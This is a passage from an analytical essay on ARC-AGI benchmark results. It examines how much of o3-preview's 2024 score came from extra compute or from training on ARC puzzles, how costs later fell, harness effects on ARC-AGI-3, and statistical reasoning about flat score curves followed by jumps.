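Ord had already made the main argument for compute in January 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. ARC Prize had plotted scores against cost per puzzle on a logarithmic axis, where a rising straight line looks like steady progress even though each further gain costs several times as much as the last. ARC Prize had said of o1 that brute force produces the same kind of line. Ord's evidence was the experiment *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran models repeatedly on mathematics and programming problems. Scores rose in an almost straight line between about 20% and 80%.

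He also objected that ARC Prize had never tested o1 and o3-preview on the same budget. He estimated that the smaller o3-preview run used more than 10 times as much compute as o1 at low effort, and the larger run more than 1,000 times as much. The larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3.

Ord then converted that gap into years. He combined Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year with hardware that gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these cut costs roughly fourfold a year, so a thousandfold gap would take five years to close. In his view, the 87.5% showed what would be affordable around 2030, and it was a mistake to read it as three months of progress. His best guess was that an AI system would beat ARC-AGI at human cost in less than six years.

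At that time Ord thought o3-preview was probably on a better trend line than o1, but he changed his mind after the March repricing. In April he wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend" and that its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. He also calculated that the larger run had produced about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, on puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

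Ord was right that the published scores allow no like-for-like comparison. His change of mind in April is less convincing, because the repricing multiplied o3-preview's costs by ten and left o1's unchanged. ARC Prize has since dropped that price. Counting tokens avoids this problem, although a token from one model may take more computation than a token from another.

### What each doubling bought

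Going from 6 to 1,024 samples, or 7.4 doublings of compute, raised o3-preview's semi-private score by 11.8 points, about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's program-writing system gained around twice as much per doubling, though o3-preview had fewer unsolved puzzles left. If voting stopped helping at about 100 samples, the whole gain came from the first four doublings, at about 2.9 points each.

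The jump from o1 to o3-preview was much larger. o1 scored 35% with 22,000 tokens per puzzle, and the smaller o3-preview run scored 75.7% with 3.9 more doublings of tokens. The share of those 41 points that o1 could have gained from the extra tokens alone depends on the assumed rate of gain. The next table applies three measured rates to o1.

| Assumed rate | Points per doubling | Projected o1 score at 335,000 tokens |
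|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, from 6 to 1,024 samples | 1.6 | 41% |
| o1, from medium to high effort | 5.3 | 56% |
| o1, from low to high effort | 8.8 | 70% |

Compute could account for anything from 6 to 35 of the 41 points. The lowest projection is probably too low, because o3-preview's rate comes from near the top of the scale, where gains are harder to make. The highest is probably too high, because o1's gains were already shrinking, from almost 12 points per doubling between low and medium effort to only about 5 between medium and high. All these rates are very rough because they rest on a few puzzles. Knoop's estimate of about 50% for o1 pro gives the middle projection some support, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens o1 pro used.

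The released o3 gives a better idea of what the model itself contributed. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI did not train this version directly on ARC puzzles and gave it less test-time compute than o3-preview. In June 2025, ARC Prize measured it at 60.8% at high effort, at a cost of 50 cents per puzzle. o1 at high effort cost about $1.32 per puzzle, at $60 per million tokens. The released o3 therefore beat o1 by 26 points at less than half the cost, though part of the saving may come from a lower price per token.

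This suggests a better model can explain roughly 60% of the jump from o1 to o3-preview. Ord estimated the share at about half, using the released o3's score of 53% at medium effort, and added that the released version might have had four months of further work. The remaining 15 points, from 60.8% to 75.7%, must come from some mix of extra samples, training on ARC puzzles and other differences between the models.

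### Other systems, and people, on a similar budget

The best earlier systems on the secondary leaderboard scored between 43% and 53.6% with a spending limit of $10,000. o3-preview beat the best of them by 22 points, and it stayed within that limit if its run cost $2,010 or $2,680. At the o1-pro price it would have spent twice the limit, but one extra doubling added only about 3 points to the score of Greenblatt's system, so the extra spending would not explain the lead.

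Contest entries had only about $10 of compute each, or 10 cents per puzzle, a thousandth of what the leaderboard allowed. Despite this difference, the best contest entry scored 55.5% and the best leaderboard entry scored 53.6%. The two groups used different methods and different hidden puzzles, so this is not a clean experiment. Chollet and colleagues concluded that beating ARC might not take massive compute, and it is hard to see why a large budget would have become decisive with o3-preview.

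ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Leaving aside the o1-pro estimate, o3-preview's smaller run cost four or five times as much per puzzle, and its larger run cost 700 to 900 times as much.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would cost. If a model costs more to run because it is doing a longer job, a person would cost more too, so the AI is still just as good value. Gains that come from spending more relative to a person are the worrying ones, because they can't go on for long before the person is cheaper. In a reply, Ord agreed that some scaling is harmless and some is problematic, but doubted that the post had found the right way to tell them apart.

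The distinction is easy to apply to ARC because the puzzles stayed the same. o1 at high effort cost about a quarter as much as a person, while the smaller o3-preview run cost several times as much as a person, so o3-preview's gain over o1 is partly of the worrying kind. The released o3's gain is not of that kind, because it scored much higher than o1 at about a tenth of a person's cost.

### Falling costs in 2025 and 2026

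The cost of reaching a given ARC-AGI-1 score fell very quickly after December 2024. In the table, the current estimates for o3-preview and the 2025 figures come from ARC Prize, and the 2026 figures come from Vahdati and colleagues.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
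| June 2025 | Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| June 2025 | o4-mini, high effort | 58.7% | $0.41 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | $7.17 |

The cost of reaching lower scores also fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to o1's 35% for about a thirty-fifth of the cost.

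Willison quotes ARC Prize's estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro was about 390 times more efficient than the larger o3-preview run, an improvement made in one year. Cheaper tokens don't explain the gain. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 per million output tokens, about twice the price that ARC Prize assumed for o3-preview. At that price, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 per task buys at most 69,000 tokens. o3-preview's larger run used more than 800 times as many, with about 56,000 tokens in each of its 1,024 samples. If OpenAI bills for all the tokens GPT-5.2 Pro uses, the newer model outscored that run with little more text than a single o3-preview sample.

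This fits the view of Vahdati and colleagues, who attribute most of the 390-fold drop to fewer parallel attempts. It also means the figure exaggerates the improvement, because it starts from a very wasteful run. The smaller run, at $27, is a fairer starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher 14 months later at $1.88, a fourteenfold drop in cost. That is still considerably faster than the fourfold annual drop Ord had assumed.

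Ord's guess of less than six years was right, but his estimate of about five years for closing the gap was far too long. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the 87.5% score for less than the $3 he had allowed for a person. Much of the thousandfold gap came from drawing 1,024 samples from a model that got most puzzles right with six, but Ord treated the gap as a measure of how hard the puzzles were for AI. Some of the later gains may also come from training on similar puzzles.

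A person's price is only one possible target. In *o3 oh my*, Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, estimates that the human brain does about 10^15 operations per second and probably works for minutes on the more complex puzzles. She suspects that a general system without special training on ARC would have to be well beyond human ability to solve the puzzles for 10 cents each.

Since then, ARC-AGI-1 has become too easy to show much about how cost affects the top scores. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, so the extra reasoning no longer improved the score. On ARC-AGI-2, it still raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

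### The missing comparison

A direct test of the compute explanation would be to run an older model on the same 100 puzzles with the same compute budget, prompt and method of choosing among samples as o3-preview. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest comparison for GPT-4o is Greenblatt's 43%, since his system also ran within the leaderboard's limit. This comparison favors GPT-4o, because his software could pick out a rare correct program, while a plain vote among GPT-4o's answers would rarely pick a grid that the model hardly ever produces. On this evidence, GPT-4o did not come near o3's 75.7% with a budget similar to that of the smaller run.

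o1 is the more important case, and testing it would have been cheap. At 22,000 tokens per sample, 15 samples per puzzle would have matched the smaller o3-preview run, at a cost of about $2,000 for all 100 puzzles. Even 100 samples, around where voting seems to stop helping, would have cost about $13,000. A score near 70% with 15 samples would have meant that compute explained most of the jump from o1 to o3-preview, and a score near 40% that it explained very little. A run of o3-preview with a single sample would have helped as well, by showing how much its first six samples were worth.

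Ord had asked the labs for much the same thing in January 2025. He wanted them to test each model over a range of budgets that overlapped with its predecessor's, and to plot the results beside human performance and plain repeated sampling. He assumed that OpenAI already had an internal chart comparing o1 and o3 at overlapping levels of compute.

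## How much of the jump was training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles before the December test. ARC Prize disclosed this in its announcement, in a note explaining why it had labeled the model "tuned". OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which is 300 of the 400 easier puzzles, and shared no other details. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much of the score was due to ARC data. Nobody appears to have published such a test since.

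### What OpenAI's staff said

The effect of the 300 puzzles depends partly on how OpenAI used them. A final round of fine-tuning on ARC puzzles alone would have made o3-preview more like a system built for the ARC contest. Mixing a few hundred puzzles into a huge number of other problems would probably have changed the model less. The label "tuned" suggests a final round of fine-tuning, and Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on the puzzles.

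*o3 oh my* quotes a different account from Rythm Garg of OpenAI. Garg called the model "fully general", described the ARC puzzles as "a tiny fraction" of its training data, and said OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final version further for any particular domain. When asked, Garg said the team had not been thinking about ARC while training o3, and that people at OpenAI saw it as one of many useful tests.

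The livestream was less clear. In Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of the event, someone from OpenAI calls ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting". The next remark is garbled but seems to deny any specific work on it. The two remarks are compatible if "targeting" only meant watching the score. But using exactly 75% of the puzzles for training looks deliberate, since developers often hold back part of a data set to check what a model has learned from the rest. Somebody at OpenAI probably prepared the puzzles for training, even if most of the team gave ARC little attention.

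Garg's "tiny fraction" does not settle how much the puzzles mattered. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same problem many times, so 300 puzzles might be enough to teach it how rows of digits form a picture and what kinds of rules to expect. Garg did not say whether OpenAI used the puzzles in pretraining or in reinforcement learning.

### The quarrel over the 300 puzzles

The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, published the day after the announcement, Marcus (2024) complained that OpenAI had said nothing about what o3 was trained on. He suspected that the method worked only where developers could produce many artificial problems in advance.

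Discussing the 300 puzzles in a later post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus argued that an ordinary viewer of the livestream would have thought the model took the test without preparation, seeing only a few examples per puzzle, as a person would. The transcript supports him, since Kamradt told viewers that ARC tests whether a model can learn new skills on the fly, and nobody mentioned the training. Marcus also quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model approaching AGI would not need specific training for a test like this. But Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under ARC's own rules, and he did not accuse OpenAI of training on the hidden puzzles. He objected to the impression OpenAI gave and to the lack of a score for a model without the training. He said Chollet had publicly agreed that this score would have been the best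 thing to show.

OpenAI's defenders replied that the public training set exists to be learned from. Contest entrants had trained on much more than that. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues list a collection of 400,000 artificial puzzles, more than 1,300 times as many as OpenAI said it used, and a program called Re-ARC that can generate any number of new examples for the 400 training puzzles. MindsAI had also trained on the public evaluation set, which is closer in difficulty to the hidden puzzles. Mitchell thought a solver should need little or no training on ARC, so she was also disappointed with the contest winners.

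This is a good answer to the objection that o3-preview had an unfair advantage over the contest entries. It is less helpful for the comparison with GPT-4o and o1, which most people had in mind when they spoke of a jump, because OpenAI is not known to have deliberately trained either model on ARC puzzles.

Another reply was that every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so the 300 puzzles could not contain the answers to the 100 hidden ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In the more severe kind, the test questions are in the training data, and the model can answer from memory. In the other, which the guide calls task contamination, the model has seen only a benchmark's practice questions, but even this can matter if there are enough of them. After three school mathematics problems, a model may still have to reason through the fourth,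 but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by habit. o3-preview had 300 practice puzzles, and since ARC's rules vary more than school arithmetic does, habit should take more examples to form.

The contest results also suggest that practice alone does not help much. Chollet and colleagues report that no system that predicted the output grid directly, without adapting to each puzzle, had scored above 11%, although entrants had plenty of artificial puzzles to train on. It therefore seems very unlikely that training on 300 puzzles could have raised an ordinary language model's score to 75.7%. The puzzles may have helped a reasoning model more, because it can use practice to learn how to look for a rule.

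One reader attributed the whole gain to ARC training. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered that o3 had improved on other benchmarks too. In the livestream, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 83.3% for o1, and had a rating of 2,727 on the programming site Codeforces, against 1,891 for o1. Practice on ARC's coloured grids can't explain those gains, so o3 was a better model in general, but these results don't show how much of its lead on ARC came from the practice.

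### The released o3

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the o3 model that OpenAI had released. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles. It scored 41% on the semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium effort, well below o3-preview's 75.7%. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the score to 57%.

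The high-effort run is unusable because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The 37 puzzles were also not a random sample. Answers that came back early were more often right, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed at lower effort. A later test at high effort gave 60.8%.

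The gap between the two models' scores doesn't isolate the effect of ARC training, because OpenAI had changed much else as well. The table combines ARC Prize's list of differences with details from The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

| | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Larger | Smaller, with a different architecture |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
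| Test-time compute | 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle | Less than o3-preview had |
| Training on ARC puzzles | 75% of the public training set | None directly |
| Fine-tuning for chat and products | Not reported | Yes |

The released version was a smaller model with less compute, so it would probably have scored lower even if both versions had trained on the same puzzles. Fine-tuning for chat may also have lowered its score. But OpenAI had four more months to improve it, which could have raised its score and hidden part of the effect of the ARC training. That effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the 15-point gap between 60.8% and 75.7%. It could be zero, if the smaller model and reduced compute explain the whole gap, or 25 points, if later improvements made up for 10 of them.

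ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably also had some indirect exposure to the puzzles, which have been online since 2019. Still, it beat o1's best score by 18 points at medium effort and by 26 in the later test at high effort. If OpenAI's account is right, this lead over o1 is the part of the jump hardest to attribute to training on the puzzles.

In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus treats the April scores as a failed replication and quotes Knoop as saying that the high-effort test had used up a budget of more than $50,000 and returned fewer than half the answers. But the April tests were of a different model, so they could neither replicate nor refute the December result. Marcus also suggests that Jacob Andreas's group at MIT had done better months earlier, with 61%, if the measures were the same, which they probably were not. Chollet and colleagues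 list that group at 62.8% on the public evaluation set but only 47.5% on the semi-private set, below the released o3's 53%. Marcus's claim that none of the o3 models OpenAI had released could reliably match the December score is better supported.

### The colour code and the unpublished puzzles

By late 2025, the benchmark's creators were more worried about training on ARC than they had been with o3-preview. In their report on that year's contest, Chollet and colleagues describe a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzle grids as rows of digits. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6. ARC's software uses these colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The creators concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training.

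ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit this without seeing a hidden puzzle. A model makes up new puzzles in the ARC style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something the model has practised, so it needs to adapt less. Chollet and colleagues believed something like this had happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it had raised scores.

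The colour code shows exposure to ARC but is weak evidence for so much practice. It does not help a model find a rule, and a model could have picked it up from the many web pages and programs that display ARC puzzles. The experiment by Beger and colleagues is more informative because it measures an effect on the score. GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points when symbols replaced the digits, though it still solved almost two thirds of the puzzles. Training on the puzzles has also become common. *PotARCin* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC data too, and that other leading models probably had similar exposure.

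New puzzles are a better check, because no model can have practised on them. On the 50 puzzles that the *PotARCin* team wrote, all five models produced fewer correct grids than on the public training set. When asked to write a program that carried out the rule, they succeeded on 6% to 25% of the puzzles. Some of this drop must be due to difficulty, since the team judged its puzzles harder than ARC-AGI-1 and kept any that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve. Nobody has given the same puzzles to a large group of ordinary people, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

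The results on ARC-AGI-3 point the other way. Its games have no stated rules, and ARC Prize designed each one to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. It checked for a single program that could solve two games and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

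Practice on static grids would hardly prepare a model for this. OpenAI could have trained on games in the same style, which had been public for six months, but the differences between the games should have limited the benefit. So later models have some ability to work out unfamiliar rules that does not come from practicing ARC puzzles. However, GPT-6 Astra came almost two years after o3-preview, so its score can't show how much training on 300 puzzles raised o3-preview's score in December 2024.

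### The same model without the puzzles

To measure the effect of the 300 puzzles, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of o3-preview in the same way but without them, then test both copies on the same hidden puzzles, with the same number of samples combined in the same way. ARC Prize wrote of "the ARC-untrained model" as though OpenAI already had one, but Garg's account makes this doubtful. If the puzzles were part of the general training data, a version without them might have needed its own training run, which would have cost far more than the test itself. That cost could be an innocent reason why the comparison never appeared.

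The 100 semi-private puzzles would also be too few to measure the effect of the training reliably. If the true scores were 75% with the training and 65% without it, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points, so chance could easily hide the 10-point gap. With 400 new puzzles, the standard error would fall to 3.2 points. Giving both models the same puzzles should reduce it further.

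Since OpenAI never released o3-preview, outside researchers would have to use a reasoning model with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1. They could continue reinforcement learning on two copies of it, add the 300 puzzles to the training of only one, and test both on newly written puzzles. Repeating the test with symbols in place of digits would help show whether the practice had taught the model to find rules or only to read the format. The result would be a rough guide to o3-preview, since the effect might differ in a stronger model. A gap of two or three points would suggest that the ARC training contributed little to the December score. A gap of 20 points would suggest that o3-preview would have scored about 56% without that training, close to the released o3 at medium effort.

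## What a flat curve is evidence of

Extra compute and practice on ARC puzzles explain only part of o3-preview's jump, so the years of low scores before it still need an explanation. One possibility is that language models learned more facts and patterns but got no better at unfamiliar problems, which is roughly what Chollet and Knoop meant when they said progress had stalled. Another is that the models improved all along but were still too weak for the improvement to show in the score. A third is that they lacked one particular method, and no other improvement could raise the score until someone supplied it.

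These explanations lead to different forecasts. If there was no progress, the line should stay flat. If there was hidden progress, scores should rise steeply once the models are good enough, even if developers keep working the same way. If a method was missing, scores should also rise steeply, but only after somebody finds it, and past scores contain no information about when that will happen.

### Twenty correct steps in a row

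A simple calculation illustrates hidden progress. A solver has to read the grids, identify the objects, choose a rule and write out every row of the answer, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. If a puzzle takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle with probability *p*²⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving a 20-step puzzle |
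|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 86% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose each puzzle takes 20 steps and a model must get every step right. If its accuracy per step improves from 70% to 80%, it makes a third fewer errors, but its expected score on 100 puzzles rises only from about 0 to 1. Improving from 90% to 98% would raise the score by 55 points. So a run of scores like 0%, 0% and 5% is compatible with steady improvement, and also with a long stretch of no improvement.

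The same calculation, run backwards, gives error rates per step for OpenAI's models from their scores on the semi-private set. GPT-4o's score of 5% implies an error in 14% of steps, o1-preview's 18% implies 8%, o1's 35% at high effort implies 5%, and o3-preview's 75.7% implies 1.4%. The error rate therefore fell about tenfold in the seven months after GPT-4o's release. Assuming 10 or 50 steps per puzzle changes these rates, but GPT-4o's remains about ten times o3-preview's.

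This makes hidden progress less likely to be the whole explanation. It can account for the flat early scores, but a tenfold drop in errors within seven months is fast and must have had a cause. Reasoning models are a likely one, because they can notice a wrong step and go back. A model that makes mistakes in 14% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them would have an error rate of 1.4% per step and would solve about 75% of the puzzles. In that case, the missing method turned a weak existing ability into a high score.

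Real puzzles vary in length, mistakes tend to cluster, and o3-preview had at least six samples to combine, so these error rates are only illustrations.

### What the flat years could show

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. We multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the observation if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Evidence changes the probabilities only to the extent that it is more likely under some explanations than others.

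All three explanations predicted low scores from 2020 to early 2024. The table starts with equal probabilities for the three, then updates them on the flat scores and then on Greenblatt's finding that GPT-4o could write a working program for half of a sample of puzzles if it had thousands of attempts. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of flat scores | After the flat scores | Chance of Greenblatt's result | After both |
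|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 33% | 95% | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| Hidden progress | 33% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Missing method | 33% | 90% | 34% | 40% | 33% |

Four years of flat scores changed the probability of each explanation by at most about three percentage points. Greenblatt's six days of work changed the probabilities much more, because a model that couldn't write new programs should have failed however many attempts it had. Chollet would probably dispute the 10% chance of success assumed for such a model, since he could credit the success to the software that checked the programs. Raising that figure to 40% would leave the "no progress" explanation with a probability of 28%, which is still lower than its starting probability.

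Easier puzzles could have helped in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues tested GPT-4 on very simple ones in 2023, and its score was high enough that it could go up or down.

### One chance in seven

A flat history is also evidence about how often jumps happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly chance of a jump, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Each year without a jump makes high values less plausible. After *n* such years, the average of the possible values, weighted by plausibility, is 1/(*n* + 2).

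By late 2024, ARC-AGI-1 scores had gone about five years without a jump, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of a jump in the following year. A straight line fitted to the scores puts that chance near zero.

After *n* quiet years, the chance of a jump within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After five quiet years, that is 25% for the next two years and 50% for the next six. Counting in months makes little difference, since 60 quiet months give a 16% chance of a jump in the next twelve, compared with 14% when counting in years. The rule fits Knoop's remark that "the longer it takes, the longer it takes", because each quiet year slightly lowers the chance of a jump in the next one.

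This calculation is also an illustration. It treats all years alike, although far more people were working on ARC in 2024 than in 2021, and it ignores everything we know about the models. It gives a rough lower bound on the chance of a jump in the next year, so anyone who put that chance at 1% needed a reason beyond the flat scores.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95.8%

In April 2025, ARC Prize measured the released o3 at 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, but at only 1.9% and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5% as noise. The 2020 contest winner scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and the ARChitects' 2024 system scored 2.5%, so the benchmark shows no measurable progress from four years of contestants' work or from OpenAI's new reasoning models.

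The new puzzles use the old format but combine several rules, and in many of them each step starts from the result of the one before. Chollet and colleagues report that people took 2.7 minutes on average. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take people about 30 seconds, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, so the new ones take at least five times as long. If they also need five times as many steps, then under the model of independent steps, a system's ARC-AGI-2 score should be its ARC-AGI-1 score to the fifth power. The next table compares that prediction with scores for the released o3 and for six of the models listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

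| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 | Actual ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 4% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74% | 22% | 23.5% |
| Inkling Small | 84% | 42% | 40.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 56% | 61.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 75% | 60.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 93% | 95.8% |

The fit is good for such a crude formula, though its prediction for Kimi K3 is off by 15 points. The fit does not prove that puzzles consist of independent steps, because other formulas that treat ARC-AGI-2 as a harder test of the same ability would fit about as well. But it suggests that much of the flatness on ARC-AGI-2 came from how difficult its makers had made it.

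The scores then rose fast. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and Poetiq's system 54%. By the fifth-power rule, a rise from 2.9% to 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 corresponds to a rise from about 50% to 82% on ARC-AGI-1. That second rise is large but would not have looked like a break in a trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Training on ARC-like puzzles probably explains part of this rise.

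Contest entries followed the same pattern a year later. Chollet and colleagues report that the best 2025 entry scored 24% on the private set at 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Their systems ran offline on puzzles that no commercial lab had received, so leaked test puzzles can't easily explain the scores. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Two years earlier, ARC Prize had called the lack of a Grand Prize winner strong evidence that the solution did not exist.

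### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with no stated rules, launched in March 2026, and the best model scored 0.5%. The score measures efficiency, not the share of games won. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves in a human baseline, set by a fairly good first-time player, by the number the model needs, then squares the result. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

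A model that finishes only the first level, using three times as many moves as the baseline, gets 11% of that level's one-fifteenth weight, or 0.7%. A model that finishes three levels at the baseline's pace gets 40%, but only 10% if it takes twice as many moves. The formula gives weak play a score close to zero, and the benchmark's makers rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. Scores could therefore be expected to stay flat for a long time at first, regardless of what the models were learning.

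ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of games played by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood the effect of a single move but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes a model had the right idea and dropped it. These are signs of partial ability that the scores could not reflect.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
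|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose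 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic's model because the 30.2% comes from the hidden games, which are harder. If OpenAI's two settings also roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on those games, it would have scored about 22%. The Decoder also quotes Chollet, who rejected harnesses built for the benchmark, accepted general settings open to every customer, and wanted costs and settings reported.

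ARC Prize has since published both kinds of score. Its standard harness now lets a model carry forward the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The gap was smaller at maximum effort, where it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The maximum-effort run was also cheaper with the adapter, at about $17,000 against $26,000.

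Both columns show a flat curve near zero followed by a rapid rise. With the standard harness, the record went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, and with the adapter it reached 99.9% in six. The harness probably doesn't explain the near-zero start, since tripling GPT-5.5's 0.43% would still give little more than 1%. Software tailored to particular games can raise scores far more. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test in which a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

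Some capable models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize lists them at 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap, but probably not all 70 points. So the games require something that the static puzzles do not measure, and the fifth-power rule has no counterpart for ARC-AGI-3.

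### A series built to start near zero

The way ARC's makers choose and replace versions nearly guarantees curves that start flat and end steep, so three such curves are not strong evidence that flat curves end in jumps. The makers choose puzzles that current models fail, so a version that models could already solve would never have appeared, and they stop relying on a version once models beat it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions, and in its account of the 2025 contest ARC Prize described its method as improving the benchmark in response to AI progress.

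The selection was less strict for ARC-AGI-2 than it may seem. Chollet and colleagues began work on it in late 2021, well before reasoning models existed, and mainly wanted to block brute-force search. They accepted puzzles based on how well people solved them. Still, they probably would not have launched it in March 2025 if o1 had been scoring 60%.

Selection can explain why scores on each version started near zero, but not how quickly they rose afterwards. A benchmark built to be too hard for the models of 2025 might have been too hard for those of 2030 as well. Instead, a model passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 15 months, and on ARC-AGI-3, with the Provider Adapter, after less than six. The two results aren't independent, though, because both came from successive models by the same few companies during the same period of very fast progress. Progress may be slower when the next benchmark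 is released.

A researcher can't tell from the ARC series how often flat curves end in jumps. That would require a list of benchmarks drawn up before anyone knew the results, including those on which scores stayed flat for a decade or rose slowly.

### What the flat curve got right

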